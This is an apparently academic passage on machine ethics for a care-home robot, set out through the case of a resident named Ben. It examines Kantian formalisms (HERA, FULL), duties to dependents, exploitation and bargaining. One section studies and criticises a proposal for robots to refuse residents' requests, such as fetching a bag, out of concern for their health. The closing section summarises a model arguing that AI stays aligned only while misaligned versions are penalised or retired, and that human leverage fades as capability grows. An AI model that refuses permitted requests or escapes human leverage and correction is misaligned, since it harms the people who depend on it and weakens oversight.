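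For the card table, the file could contain the following, where "A := B" means that A is true if B is.

| Part of the model | Card-table case |
|---|---|
| Action | Bring Ben |
| Background condition | Ada is awake |
| Consequences | Ben is at the table; Ben enjoys himself; Ada is cheered |
| Causal equations | Ben is at the table := bring Ben |
| | Ben enjoys himself := Ben is at the table |
| | Ada is cheered := Ben is at the table and Ada is awake |
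| Goal of the action | Ada is cheered |
| Moral patients | Ada, Ben, the robot |
| Who is affected | Ben, for the better, by being at the table and by enjoying himself |
| | Ada, for the better, by being cheered |

The model also specifies which action the robot takes and which background conditions hold. HERA can then reach a verdict in five steps:

1. It uses the equations to work out what happens. If the robot brings Ben while Ada is awake, all three consequences come true.
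2. It looks for *but-for causes*. One fact is a but-for cause of another if both are true and the second would be false without the first. If HERA sets "Ben is at the table" to false, Ada is no longer cheered, so his presence is a but-for cause of the goal.
3. It finds out who is *treated as a means*. On the narrow reading (Reading 1 in the paper), these are the patients affected by something that the act brings about and that in turn causes a goal. On the broad reading (Reading 2), they are all the patients whom any direct consequence of the act affects. Ben is treated as a means on both.
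4. It finds out who is *treated as an end*. At least one goal must affect the patient for the better, and no goal may affect the patient for the worse. The only goal here is that Ada is cheered, which does not affect Ben.
5. It applies the permission rule. The act is permitted if and only if, for every patient *p*, Means(*p*) → End(*p*). The rule fails for Ben, so HERA forbids the outing.

HERA forbids the outing even though Ben enjoys himself in the model, because his enjoyment is not one of the goals. If the designer adds "Ben enjoys himself" to the goals, the robot treats Ben as an end and HERA allows the outing. The robot's movements can be the same in both cases.

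Lindner and Bentzen's own example has the same structure. Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. HERA forbids the gift, although it benefits both women and harms nobody. Utilitarianism would allow it, and Lindner and Bentzen knew of no other formalised moral principle that could forbid an act with no bad effects. HERA allows the gift if Bob also has Alice's happiness as a goal.

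The two readings give different verdicts on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a tram from five people towards one. On the narrow reading, HERA allows the agent to pull the lever because the one person's death does not save the five, who would survive even if he did too. On the broad reading, HERA forbids it because the act affects him and none of the agent's goals benefits him.

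Lindner and Bentzen let the designer choose which reading to use. The broad reading would be very demanding for a care robot. If vacuuming Ben's room disturbed Ada next door, the robot would not be allowed to vacuum unless one of its goals benefited her.

HERA forbids the lifting test on both readings if the goal is only to make other residents' mornings easier. Unlike the utilitarian verdict, this verdict does not depend on how many residents benefit. But if the home also plans to use the new method on Ben, and the designer lists his easier mornings as a goal, HERA allows the test however badly it bruises him, because the model records only whether an effect is good or bad, not how large it is. Lindner and Bentzen's program similarly allows a man to have his leg amputated to save his life. That verdict is easier to accept, because he gets the whole benefit of the operation.

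### Goals, patients and causes

The card-table verdict depends on what the designer writes in the file. Each row below makes one change to the original model.

| Change to the model | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ben's enjoyment becomes a goal | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only his enjoyment affects Ben, not being at the table | Allowed | Forbidden |
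| Nothing affects Ben | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ben is not on the list of patients | Allowed | Allowed |

#### Declared goals

Adding a goal to the file does not by itself benefit Ben, and the definition does not require the goal to be achieved. Suppose that, in the model, Ben enjoys the game only when he has slept well, and last night he slept badly. HERA still classifies him as treated as an end because his enjoyment is on the list of goals, and it permits the robot to take him to the game even though he will not enjoy it in the model.

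A goal makes a moral difference if it changes what the robot does. A robot that has Ben's enjoyment as a goal watches his face, moves him out of the draught and takes him back to his room when he becomes restless, even if Ada is still enjoying herself. The home could test this by observing what the robot does when the two goals conflict. If it keeps Ben at the table whenever Ada is happy, it does not actually have his enjoyment as a goal.

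Even on a good morning, when Ben enjoys the game, the robot's reason for bringing him can be unacceptable although the outing itself is acceptable. Kleingeld makes the same distinction about Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children the regular price out of self-interest, saying that his action is permissible but his principle is not. In a robot, the bad reason matters mainly because the robot will act on it again when Ben is not enjoying himself.

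#### The list of patients

HERA covers only the patients that the designer lists. The dog, the cleaning robot and an unexpected visitor have no protection unless someone includes them. Lindner and Bentzen include the agent itself, following Kant's view that people have duties to themselves, but this gives a service robot a status in the model that many philosophers would deny it.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, criticises Lindner and Bentzen for basing moral evaluation on an informal and subjective notion of who is affected. The table shows how much depends on this notion. If Ben sleeps in his wheelchair and the designer records no effect on him, the robot may park him at the table like a piece of furniture, even though this seems a clear case of using him merely as a means. Ben's feelings about the outing are uncertain, so the designer would have to guess which entry is right.

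#### The causal model

Nallur notes that a human also has to build HERA's causal models in advance and that the agent cannot change them when circumstances change. If Ben becomes frightened of the card table in March, a model written in January will still represent him as enjoying it.

The but-for definition of a cause creates a further problem. Suppose Ada's sister is visiting and would cheer her up just as well without Ben. His presence is then no longer necessary for the goal, so on the narrow reading he is not treated as a means, and HERA allows the robot to bring him for Ada's sake alone. It would not allow this if Ben were needed. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that their definition cannot handle some cases with more than one possible cause, and point to more sophisticated definitions that could replace it.

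### A logic for the formula of universal law

Under Kant's *formula of universal law*, people should act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is a personal principle of the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Olson's logic for the formula, FULL (Formula of the Universal Law Logic), doesn't list forbidden acts or require anyone to specify who is helped or harmed. Olson presents this as its main advantage.

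Philosophers disagree about what would make a maxim fail. FULL uses the practical interpretation, which O'Neill and Korsgaard defend. On this interpretation, a maxim is impermissible if the action would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted in the same way. The logic tests a maxim in three steps:

1. The agent wills a world in which the maxim is a universal law.
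2. The agent also wills to act on the maxim in that world.
3. The logic checks whether these two acts of will, together with background facts, lead to a contradiction. If they do, the maxim is impermissible.

Olson proves three results about an agent called Karli. In the first, Karli wants to get travel money from a friend by falsely promising to repay it. The background facts are that someone else also wants travel money, that a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it, and that lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, lenders would believe none of them. Karli would then will both that her promise gets her the money and that it does not.

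In the second case, Karli wants to murder a rival candidate so that she can get a job and keep it securely. If everyone did this, someone who wanted the job more than they wanted Karli to be safe would murder her, so killing her rival would not let her keep the job securely. In the third, she tries to get more leisure by never helping anyone. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that every rational agent needs someone's help to stay alive. If nobody helped anyone, Karli would not be alive to want leisure.

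FULL can also give different results for acts that look alike. A surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save her life passes the test, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon with that purpose operated.

Now take the robot's maxim: "I will bring Ben to the card table in order to cheer Ada." FULL replaces Ada, who is part of the purpose, with "everyone", and Ben, who appears only in the action, with "someone". With *x* for the agent, *y* for the person to be cheered and *z* for the person brought to the table, the universal law is

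∀*x*, *y*: Wills(*x*, Cheered(*y*)) → ∃*z*: Does(*x*, bring(*z*))

Company would still cheer people up if everyone provided it, so there is no contradiction and FULL permits the outing. Ben's enjoyment and consent do not affect the result. HERA forbids the same outing when Ada's pleasure is the only goal, although Kant regarded the two formulas as versions of one principle.

The lifting test seems to pass as well. Suppose a developer's maxim is "I will test the lift on someone who cannot object, in order to improve it." If every developer did the same, the tests would still improve the lifts. The murder maxim fails because Karli wants lasting security and is as easy to kill as her rival. A human developer could run into a similar contradiction if she were testing the lift to secure a safe old age, since she might one day be a frail resident herself, but the robot will never be one. Olson's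 proof about helping would also need changes to apply to the robot, because it assumes that whoever wills anything must be alive.

The wording of the maxim also matters. Olson admits that FULL takes maxims as given, and that Karli's murder might pass if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells. "I will bring a resident to the table" and "I will use a man who cannot refuse" may describe the same outing. Choosing between these descriptions probably requires some of the moral judgement that FULL was meant to reduce.

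Deception is the kind of use FULL seems best able to forbid, but its proof protects Ben less than Ada. Suppose the robot gets Ben to the table by telling him that his daughter is waiting there. The proof against false promises assumes that people stop believing promises once false ones are common. Ada would stop believing the robot after a few mornings. Ben forgets each lie by the next day, so the lie would keep working on him even if everyone told it, and the contradiction that rules out Karli's promise would not arise.

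## The duty to help those who depend on the robot

If the robot leaves Ben in his room all morning, it is not using him. A robot that never used anyone merely as a means could therefore still neglect him every day.

### The drowning example

Lindner and Bentzen found this gap in their own program. In their example, Alice is drowning, and Bob can rescue her or refrain. Under the model's single equation, Alice drowns if there has been an accident and Bob does not rescue her. The goal of rescuing is that she survives, and refraining has no goal.

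HERA permits Bob either to rescue Alice or to refrain. On the narrow reading, he uses nobody when he refrains, because refraining has no goal to which anyone could be a means. On the broad reading, he uses Alice only if she suffers a direct consequence of his refraining. HERA does not treat his refraining as a cause of her death, because the equation includes only the rescue that did not happen.

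Kant writes that everyone should try to further other people's ends as far as he can. Lindner and Bentzen turn this into a *meritorious principle*, which requires the agent to choose, among the permitted acts, one whose goals benefit the most moral patients. Under this principle, Bob must rescue Alice, because rescuing her benefits one person and refraining benefits nobody. If several acts tie, the agent may choose among them freely or at random.

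Suppose the care-home robot has one session left each morning. Ada and another quick resident, Cora, want it to deal cards for them in the lounge, while Ben is alone in his room. The card game benefits two people and a visit to Ben benefits one, so the robot goes to the lounge every morning.

Under this principle, how much each person benefits does not matter, so the robot would still choose the lounge if Ben were thirsty and could not reach his glass. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible second condition, to protect as many people as possible from harm by circumstances. That would favour a thirsty Ben, but they do not say which condition should prevail when the two conflict. Oddly, because the robot is itself on the list of patients, charging its own battery could benefit as many patients as visiting Ben.

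The designer could improve matters by treating a whole week as one act. A week of card games with a single visit to Ben benefits three people, so the robot would have to visit him once but would have no reason to go twice.

### Imperfect duties and Ross's list

Kant treats helping people as a different kind of duty from not using them. The Kant Lexicon's *Perfect duties* describes perfect duties as strictly owed, with no exceptions for what a person would rather do. Imperfect duties, such as helping others, are meritorious.

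Scholars disagree about how much freedom an imperfect duty leaves. On the "rigorist" interpretation, people may not pass up any available act of kindness to pursue a nonmoral interest. On the "latitudinal" interpretation, which Galvin defends in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, they sometimes may. This disagreement matters much less for a robot than for a nurse who wants to finish her coffee, because the robot has no nonmoral interests. Neither interpretation therefore excuses a charged robot for standing idle. But avoiding idleness is not enough, since a robot that spent every free minute with Ada would still neglect Ben.

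W. D. Ross gave a longer list of duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930): keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not causing harm. Each is a *prima facie* duty, which means it holds unless a weightier one conflicts with it. No formula ranks them, so people have to judge each case.

Under Ross's list of duties, Ben has a stronger claim if he has a history with the robot. If the robot told him it would come at ten, it has a reason to go to him that does not apply to Ada and Cora, even though there are two of them. The same is true if it broke his radio yesterday. Without such a history, Ben's claim rests mainly on the duty to help others, and the card game benefits more people. Ross's duty of justice adds little to Ben's claim, since it concerns giving people happiness in proportion to merit, not need.

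Some machine ethicists have built programs that learn how to rank such duties. Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas doubt that machines need the duties, as van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015) report in *Machine Medical Ethics*. They propose a form of act utilitarianism in which the machine looks for a good enough result instead of the best one, and they show that it gives the same verdict as the duties in one medical case. But agreement in one case is weak evidence. The two methods could easily disagree about whether the robot should break a promise to Ben to give others a little more pleasure.

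### Doing harm and allowing it

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (Woollard, 2024) reviews attempts to explain the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Many people believe that doing harm is harder to justify. If they are right, the robot needs a better reason to frighten Ben than to stay away and leave him equally unhappy.

James Rachels challenged the distinction between doing and allowing harm with two cases. In each, a man stands to inherit money if his young cousin dies. The first man drowns the boy in the bath. The second plans to do the same, but finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems just as bad as the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Warren Quinn answers that the distinction is mainly about what can justify an act, and less about other moral judgements, such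 as how bad the person is. Neither man has any justification. A robot that leaves Ben alone to help two other people might be justified, even if the same benefit could not justify hurting him.

The case of a robot that stops helping someone is less clear. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, proposes that withdrawing aid counts as killing if the aid was already working, complete and self-sustaining, but as letting die if it still needed further contributions from the person giving it. By analogy, a robot harms Ben if it takes away the glass of water it has put beside him, but only allows him to go hungry if it stops halfway through feeding him.

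Yet abandoning Ben's meal seems much worse than failing to feed a stranger, especially if the nurses no longer come at mealtimes because the robot feeds him. The distinction between doing and allowing does not explain this. A better explanation is that Ben depends on the robot for the meal.

### Responsibility for the vulnerable

Philosophers have traditionally explained special responsibilities to family, friends or clients by saying that people take them on voluntarily. Goodin (1985), in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, argues that these responsibilities come from the vulnerability of the person who needs help. *The Vulnerability Principle* sets out his principle that the more someone depends on an agent's choices, the greater that agent's responsibility to protect them.

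A duty based on dependence extends responsibility to those with whom nobody has made an agreement. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* points out that people can consent to duties only in dealings with other moral agents, so consent cannot explain special duties to animals. If the robot is the only one awake at night who can fill the dog's bowl, the dog depends on the robot. The essay adds that promises and reciprocity still explain part of many special duties.

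Goodin's principle seems to favour going to Ben's room over the lounge. Ada and Cora can play cards without the robot, telephone a friend or call a nurse. If the robot doesn't visit Ben, perhaps nobody will before lunch.

However, the result depends on what "vulnerable" means. If it means only how much welfare a party could lose, Ada is more vulnerable than Ben to the robot's choice, because she gains 3 points from a session and he gains 2. To favour Ben, the robot has to consider what each could get elsewhere, which a utilitarian can do too. If Ada and Cora would each get 2.5 points from playing on their own, the robot adds only half a point for each, or 1 point in total. A visit to Ben adds 2, so a utilitarian robot would also go to him. Goodin's principle differs more from utilitarianism in explaining why the responsibility falls on a particular party, the one Ben depends on.

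A robot can also create the dependence. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and found arguments that robots may reduce neglect by relieving tired staff and may make old people less dependent on others. They also found arguments that robots may make old people dependent on technology, which causes serious problems when a robot breaks down. On Goodin's view, a home that replaces nurses' visits with a robot's takes on more responsibility for Ben, and must have someone ready when the robot fails.

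### Caring roles and care ethics

The home also has duties to Ben because it accepted him as a resident. Philosophers call these *special obligations*, as opposed to duties everyone owes to everyone. For a consequentialist, they matter only as a way of producing good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* explains that a consequentialist has no reason to keep a promise when breaking it would produce more value. On the ordinary view, the home owes Ben care even if a stranger would benefit more from the same hour.

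But Ada and Cora are residents too, and the caring role gives them, as well as Ben, a claim on the home. That claim can rule out leaving Ben with nothing, but it does not settle how many sessions he should get unless his contract or care plan specifies a number.

Care ethics pays more attention to how people meet a need. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* explains that Tronto divides care into four connected phases, each with its own value. The last column applies them to Ben.

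| Phase | Value | What the robot could do for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Attentiveness | Notice that he has been alone since breakfast |
| Caring for | Responsibility | Visit him, or make sure that a nurse does |
| Care-giving | Competence | Speak slowly enough for him to follow |
| Care-receiving | Responsiveness | Watch how he reacts, and change or end the visit if it upsets him |

Aimee van Wynsberghe based a design method, care-centred value-sensitive design, on this scheme. According to *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, the method rests on the idea that technology is never morally neutral. Designers study where the robot will work, what task it will do, who is involved and whether it will assist a carer or replace one. They then ask how the design would affect the four values. A robot designed to go only to residents who call it would fail on attentiveness.

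The method is less useful for deciding who gets the last session, because Ben's need for company and Ada's wish for a game can both be real, and the four values don't rank one resident's need above another's. Yet *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* notes that van Wynsberghe seems to assume that these values and enough detail about the setting will resolve any conflict. There is also little evidence of how the method works in practice. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* describes it as widely acclaimed but reports no known empirical study that has followed it.

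### Comparing individual complaints

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism does offer a way to compare the residents' claims. It holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so small complaints from many people do not together outweigh one person's larger complaint. Ben cannot reasonably reject a principle that burdens him if every alternative would burden somebody else more.

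On this account, the lifting test is impermissible, whether or not it uses Ben, because his complaint about losing 4 points is larger than any other resident's complaint about missing 1, however many residents there are. Scanlon also thinks that intentions do not directly affect whether an act is permissible, so adding Ben's comfort to the robot's list of goals would not make the test permissible.

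The choice between the lounge and Ben's room is harder. If only the welfare at stake in one session counts, Ada's complaint about missing 3 points is stronger than Ben's about missing 2. But Scanlon's theory applies to general principles. If the robot always helped the larger group, Ben would be alone every morning, whereas if it alternated, Ada and Cora would miss some of their games. People can also object to how a principle treats them. Under Scanlon's theory, someone can reject a principle that assigns burdens by race, even if a lottery would have given that person the same burden. Ben could similarly object to a rule that put confused residents last.

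Ben does not have to make this objection himself, because the principle fails if someone could reasonably reject it. For animals, Scanlon suggests imagining a trustee to whom people must justify their conduct. Utilitarians find this too indirect, since hurting the dog seems wrong simply because the dog suffers.

Scanlon also derives a *Rescue Principle*, under which it is wrong to let something very bad happen to someone if preventing it takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. This fills the gap in the drowning example. It would also require the robot to go to Ben when he cannot reach his water, since the others would lose only part of a card game.

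Parfit thinks that refusing to combine complaints can lead to terrible results. Suppose a woman called Blue and many other people each face 100 days of pain, and we can spare either Blue all 100 days or everyone, including her, 10 days. Blue would lose more under the second option than any other person would lose under the first, so if complaints can't be combined, it seems that she must get all the relief, even if there are a million others. Parfit would let the others combine their complaints and would give worse-off people stronger claims, which would bring Scanlon's theory close to the priority view.

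### Taurek's coin

If everyone's complaint is equally strong, comparing complaints one by one does not settle whom to help. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines a limited supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it, and five others need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six a 50% chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people on one side. He argues that nobody suffers the combined loss of five deaths, because each of the five loses one life, just as the sixth person would.

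Many contractualists still want to save the five. They imagine one of the five objecting that a coin toss would be fair between two people, but here it gives no weight to the others in the larger group. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, replies that the additional person's claim tips the balance only in combination with somebody else's, so the argument adds claims together after all.

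Taurek also argues that if a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, a bystander may save the man's arm too. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asks whether any difference between the man and the bystander could explain why only the bystander has to save the life. One obvious difference is that the arm belongs to the man. A robot has no arm or friend of its own at stake, so it cannot claim the same freedom to put one party first. *Don't Count on Taurek* raises the separate problem that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* offers a compromise that values both saving more people and giving everyone an equal chance. A coin toss might then be right for two people against one, but not for five against one.

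Even if a robot should consider how many people it can help, trivial benefits may not count. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, consider a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's sore throat. They argue for tossing a coin, because a sore throat cannot justify taking away someone's 50% chance of living. The meritorious principle, however, counts even trivial benefits. If Ada and Ben were both choking in different rooms, and Cora was next to Ada waiting for her newspaper, the robot would go to Ada because that would benefit two people. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, defends *partial aggregation*, the view that smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one only if they are serious enough in comparison.

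Taurek's paper ends with a case that is especially relevant to a care home. A volcano threatens an island with many people in the north and a few in the south. Taurek accepts that the captain of the only rescue ship may have a duty to sail north, because the islanders own the ship together and could have agreed on that policy beforehand. If nobody knows where they will be, a rule to save the larger group gives each person the best chance. But if some people always live in the south, the rule does not treat them as having an equal claim.

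A care-home robot is also a shared resource. Suppose that each morning one of the three residents, chosen at random, is alone and the other two are together. Each resident has a two-thirds chance of help if the robot always goes to the pair, and a one-half chance if it tosses a coin to decide where to go. All three should therefore prefer that it always go to the pair. But if Ben is always the one who is alone, that rule gives him no chance of help, while the coin still gives him one half. The robot could instead alternate each morning, which would give Ben help half the time without the long runs of bad luck a coin can produce.

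### Whose duty it is

The captain's duty comes from the shipowners' policy, and the robot's position is similar. In *Machine Medical Ethics*, as van Rysewyk and Pontier summarise, Rob van den Hoven van Genderen argues that machines are best seen as assistants, workers or servants and should never have full human obligations. On this view, the care home owes Ben the help, and the robot is one way of providing it.

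The home could then meet its duty by sending a nurse to Ben while the robot deals cards. At the least, the robot should tell the staff when it leaves him waiting. If the home bought only one robot and reduced the staff, it cannot excuse neglect by saying that the robot was busy. Adam Henschke, in the same book, argues that when money is short, more of it should go to nurses, nursing homes and family carers than to expensive machines that may serve only a few people. Goodin argues that a welfare state can make dependence morally acceptable in a way that more individual forms of help cannot.

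### When protection becomes paternalism

A robot that has to protect dependent people may override their choices for their own good, which is called *paternalism*. *Why bioethics needs a concept* (2025) argues that bioethics needs a proper theory of vulnerability to judge actions taken in the name of protecting vulnerable people. It also notes that all people are vulnerable in some way. Calling Ben vulnerable is therefore not enough to justify overriding his choices while respecting Ada's.

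Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, propose that care robots should sometimes refuse requests, as guide dogs learn to refuse unsafe commands. Their example is Mohammed, a resident with respiratory problems and depression who misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch a bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum, but he insists on the bag. It then reasons in five steps:

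1. Its lasting, or *global*, objective is to protect his physical and mental health.
2. Its immediate, or *local*, objective is to help him relax.
3. It works out how he plans to relax. Since he refused the gum and still wants the bag, it concludes that he wants a cigarette.
4. It checks this plan against its global objective and finds a conflict.
5. It looks for a way to resolve the conflict. It declines to fetch the bag and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

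Paster and colleagues recognise that refusing Mohammed's request could make his depression worse, so the robot should choose its words carefully. It might simply tell a visitor who made the same request that smoking is not allowed.

But the third step is a weak basis for a refusal, because the robot treats Mohammed's insistence as evidence of what he is hiding. Paster and colleagues admit that the bag might contain only a phone, and that they assume Mohammed shares the robot's concern for his health, when he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. Their framework does not specify when disobedience is justified or how to handle conflicts between residents. They propose testing it in simulations and a video game, but report no results.

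Refusal can still be right. If Ben asks the robot to open the front door on a freezing night and does not understand the danger, it should keep the door shut and call a nurse. Mohammed's case differs because nothing in the example suggests he misunderstands the risks of smoking. The home can forbid smoking indoors to protect other people, but that does not entitle the robot to keep his bag from him. It could ask what he wants from the bag, bring it and remind him of the rule.

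If the robot refused to fetch a bag, a resident who can walk could get it himself, but one who cannot walk would lose access to his own belongings. The robot's refusals therefore place the greatest limits on the people who depend on it most.

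## Exploitation and bargaining with a weaker party

When residents depend on a robot, its manufacturer can profit from them. Suppose the manufacturer wants recordings of people with dementia to improve its speech recognition. The robot offers Ben a visit if he lets it record him. He enjoys the visit and doesn't mind the microphone, so both sides gain. The deal may still exploit him, that is, take unfair advantage of his weakness.

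### A deal that helps both sides

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) separates harmful from mutually beneficial exploitation, a distinction that owes much to Alan Wertheimer. Harmful exploitation leaves the victim worse off, as when a con artist takes an old man's savings. In mutually beneficial exploitation, both parties gain but the terms are unfair, as when a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off paying than dying of thirst, but she would be better off still at a fair price.

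The second kind is puzzling. Suppose Ben has had his full share of sessions, so the robot is allowed to leave him alone for the rest of the day. It offers him an extra visit in return for recordings, and he accepts. The deal is voluntary, helps both sides and harms nobody else. If the robot is allowed to do nothing for Ben, how can it be wrong to make a deal he prefers to nothing? The *non-worseness claim* is the view that such a deal cannot be morally worse than no deal.

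Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim. Someone who accepts it but is sure that exploiting Ben is wrong can conclude instead that leaving him alone is worse than it seemed.

The claim does not cover a visit within Ben's share. The home owes him some company because he depends on it, so a robot that demanded recordings in return for such a visit would be making him trade for something he is already owed. The claim also assumes that Ben consents, which is doubtful if he doesn't understand what the recordings are for.

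### Why a utilitarian and HERA may approve

Under the highest-total rule, Ada gets all six sessions because she gains 3 points from each and Ben gains 2. If recording Ben for one session is also worth 2 points to other people, who will get robots that understand them better, a session with him adds 4 points. The robot therefore gives him all six, and he ends the morning at 16 instead of 4. A utilitarian would consider the deal a clear improvement, however unevenly it divides the benefits.

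A utilitarian could still object to making the visits conditional. If Ben refuses the recording and the robot has nothing else to do, a visit is worth 2 points, so the robot should go anyway.

HERA, the program that checks whether an act uses someone merely as a means, can also permit the deal if the designer lists Ben's enjoyment as a goal and enters no harm from the recording. Because the program does not account for the size of benefits, it would permit one short visit in return for permanent rights to Ben's voice, just as it would permit a fair exchange.

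### What could make the deal wrong

One answer is that the price is unfair, but a fair price is hard to define. If a fair price splits the gains equally, and the hiker values her life at $1 million, then she exploits the seller, because she gets about 99.9% of the gains from buying the water.

Wertheimer instead compares the price with the one a competitive market would set if neither side were under special pressure or short of information. If other firms pay people for recordings, the manufacturer could compare its offer to Ben with theirs. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, notes that this test leaves out how well off the two parties are apart from the transaction, and that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds it conservative. Sample herself asks whether the weaker party's basic needs are met. Her standard also misses some cases, such as a rich man buying another rich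 man's yacht at an unfairly low price.

Nicholas Vrousalis argues that exploitation is wrong because it is a form of domination. On this account, the manufacturer exploits Ben if it uses its power over him to get him to do something that enriches it, even if the terms are fair. Richard Arneson replies that someone who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer at a normal price also profits from a weakness, but does nothing wrong. Profiting from power over someone therefore does not seem to be wrong unless the terms are also unfair.

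Robert Goodin argues that pressing an advantage against vulnerable people violates the duty to protect them, whatever made them vulnerable. This fits Ben's case well, because no wrong caused his loneliness. But Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation requires an earlier injustice, so on his view a company that profited from loneliness caused only by illness would not be exploiting anyone.

Benjamin Ferguson adds that someone exploits another party only if they believe, or negligently fail to believe, that their gains wrong that party. A robot may have no such beliefs, but a manufacturer that wrote the robot's offer can hardly claim ignorance.

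Even if the deal is wrong, a ban could hurt Ben. Allen Wood warns that stopping such deals may leave vulnerable people to "an even worse fate than being exploited". If a ban left no recordings to collect, a robot that maximises the total would go back to Ada. A ban works better when the stronger side would rather improve its terms than lose the deal. Wood also suggests removing the hardship that makes people exploitable, which in Ben's case could mean sending him a human visitor.

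### Nash's bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for what rational parties would agree on. Each party has a *fallback*, which is what it gets without a deal. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

Suppose the manufacturer and Ben have 100 units of benefit to divide. Without a deal, the manufacturer can buy recordings elsewhere and get 40, while Ben gets 0. If the manufacturer receives *x*, the product of their gains from the deal is (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*).

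| Manufacturer gets | Ben gets | Manufacturer's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | **900** |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| 90 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 500 |

The solution is 70 for the manufacturer and 30 for Ben. Each gets half of the 60 units the deal adds, and the manufacturer also keeps the 40 it could have had without a deal. If a weekly visit from a volunteer raised Ben's fallback to 20, the manufacturer would get 60 and Ben 40. Wood's remedy would thus get Ben better terms without restricting the deal.

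Nash showed that only this rule satisfies four conditions, including that no available deal would be better for both parties and that parties in identical positions are treated alike. These are conditions for rational agreement, and the result can still be unfair because the rule takes each party's fallback as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who needs cash after a burglary. She might sell her phone for $1,000 if she had more time, but she will now take $100. Nash's rule takes her desperation as given, like any other fact about her bargaining position.

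### Hume, Gauthier and those with nothing to offer

Some philosophers base justice on mutual advantage. In *Of Justice*, Hume argues that rules of justice exist only because they are useful to people who live together as rough equals. He imagines rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to resist them. Humans would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice, and the creatures could have no property. Hume thinks animals are plainly in this position. On his view, the robot should be gentle with the dog, but the dog could not be a victim of injustice.

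Hume adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards Native Americans, and abandoned justice and even humanity in treating them. His example shows a danger in his theory, since the stronger side usually decides who is too weak to be owed justice.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) derives moral rules from a bargain between rational, self-interested people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier's bargainers measure each person's concession as a share of the most that person could gain, and they make the largest concession as small as possible. In the example above, the manufacturer and Ben could each gain at most 60 over their fallbacks. At 70 and 30, each gives up half of that gain, so Gauthier's rule gives the same split as Nash's.

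Gauthier's *Lockean proviso* also bars anyone from entering the bargain with an advantage gained by making others worse off. If the manufacturer had driven away Ben's other visitors so that he would accept its offer, the proviso would rule out the resulting advantage. But it would not rule out an advantage that came from his dementia, because nobody caused the dementia.

The theory may also exclude animals and severely disabled people, because self-interested bargainers have a reason to make terms only with those who can benefit or threaten them. Ben has something to offer while the manufacturer wants recordings of his speech. Once it has enough, it no longer has a reason to make terms with him, though his needs are the same.

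Lawrence Becker replies that mutual advantage supports an insurance scheme that gives decent care to anyone who needs it. However, people who know they are healthy have little reason to pay the same premiums as those who are already disabled. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that people who rely on care contribute by trusting their carers, which makes cooperation easier for everyone. Ben might contribute this way on a good day. Andrew Cohen suggests that a bargainer can make the dog's protection a condition of her own cooperation. Ada could do this, but the dog would be safe only while somebody with bargaining power cared about it.

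### When the stronger side no longer needs the weaker

One recent model puts the whole human population in Ben's position. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines the hope that humans and AI will always need each other and so remain good partners. *Mutualism* is a biologists' term for a relationship in which each side does better than it would without the other. The argument has four premises:

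1. Mutualism lasts only as long as humans are better off than they were before AI.
2. Humans are better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI, or if the AI is sufficiently aligned with them, meaning that it gives enough weight to their welfare.
3. As AI becomes more capable, humans lose that leverage.
4. AI stays sufficiently aligned only as long as misaligned versions reliably suffer losses, for instance because developers retire them.

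Therefore, as AI grows more capable, mutualism lasts only as long as these losses do. The first premise is a definition, the second and fourth are results of the model, and the third is an assumption.

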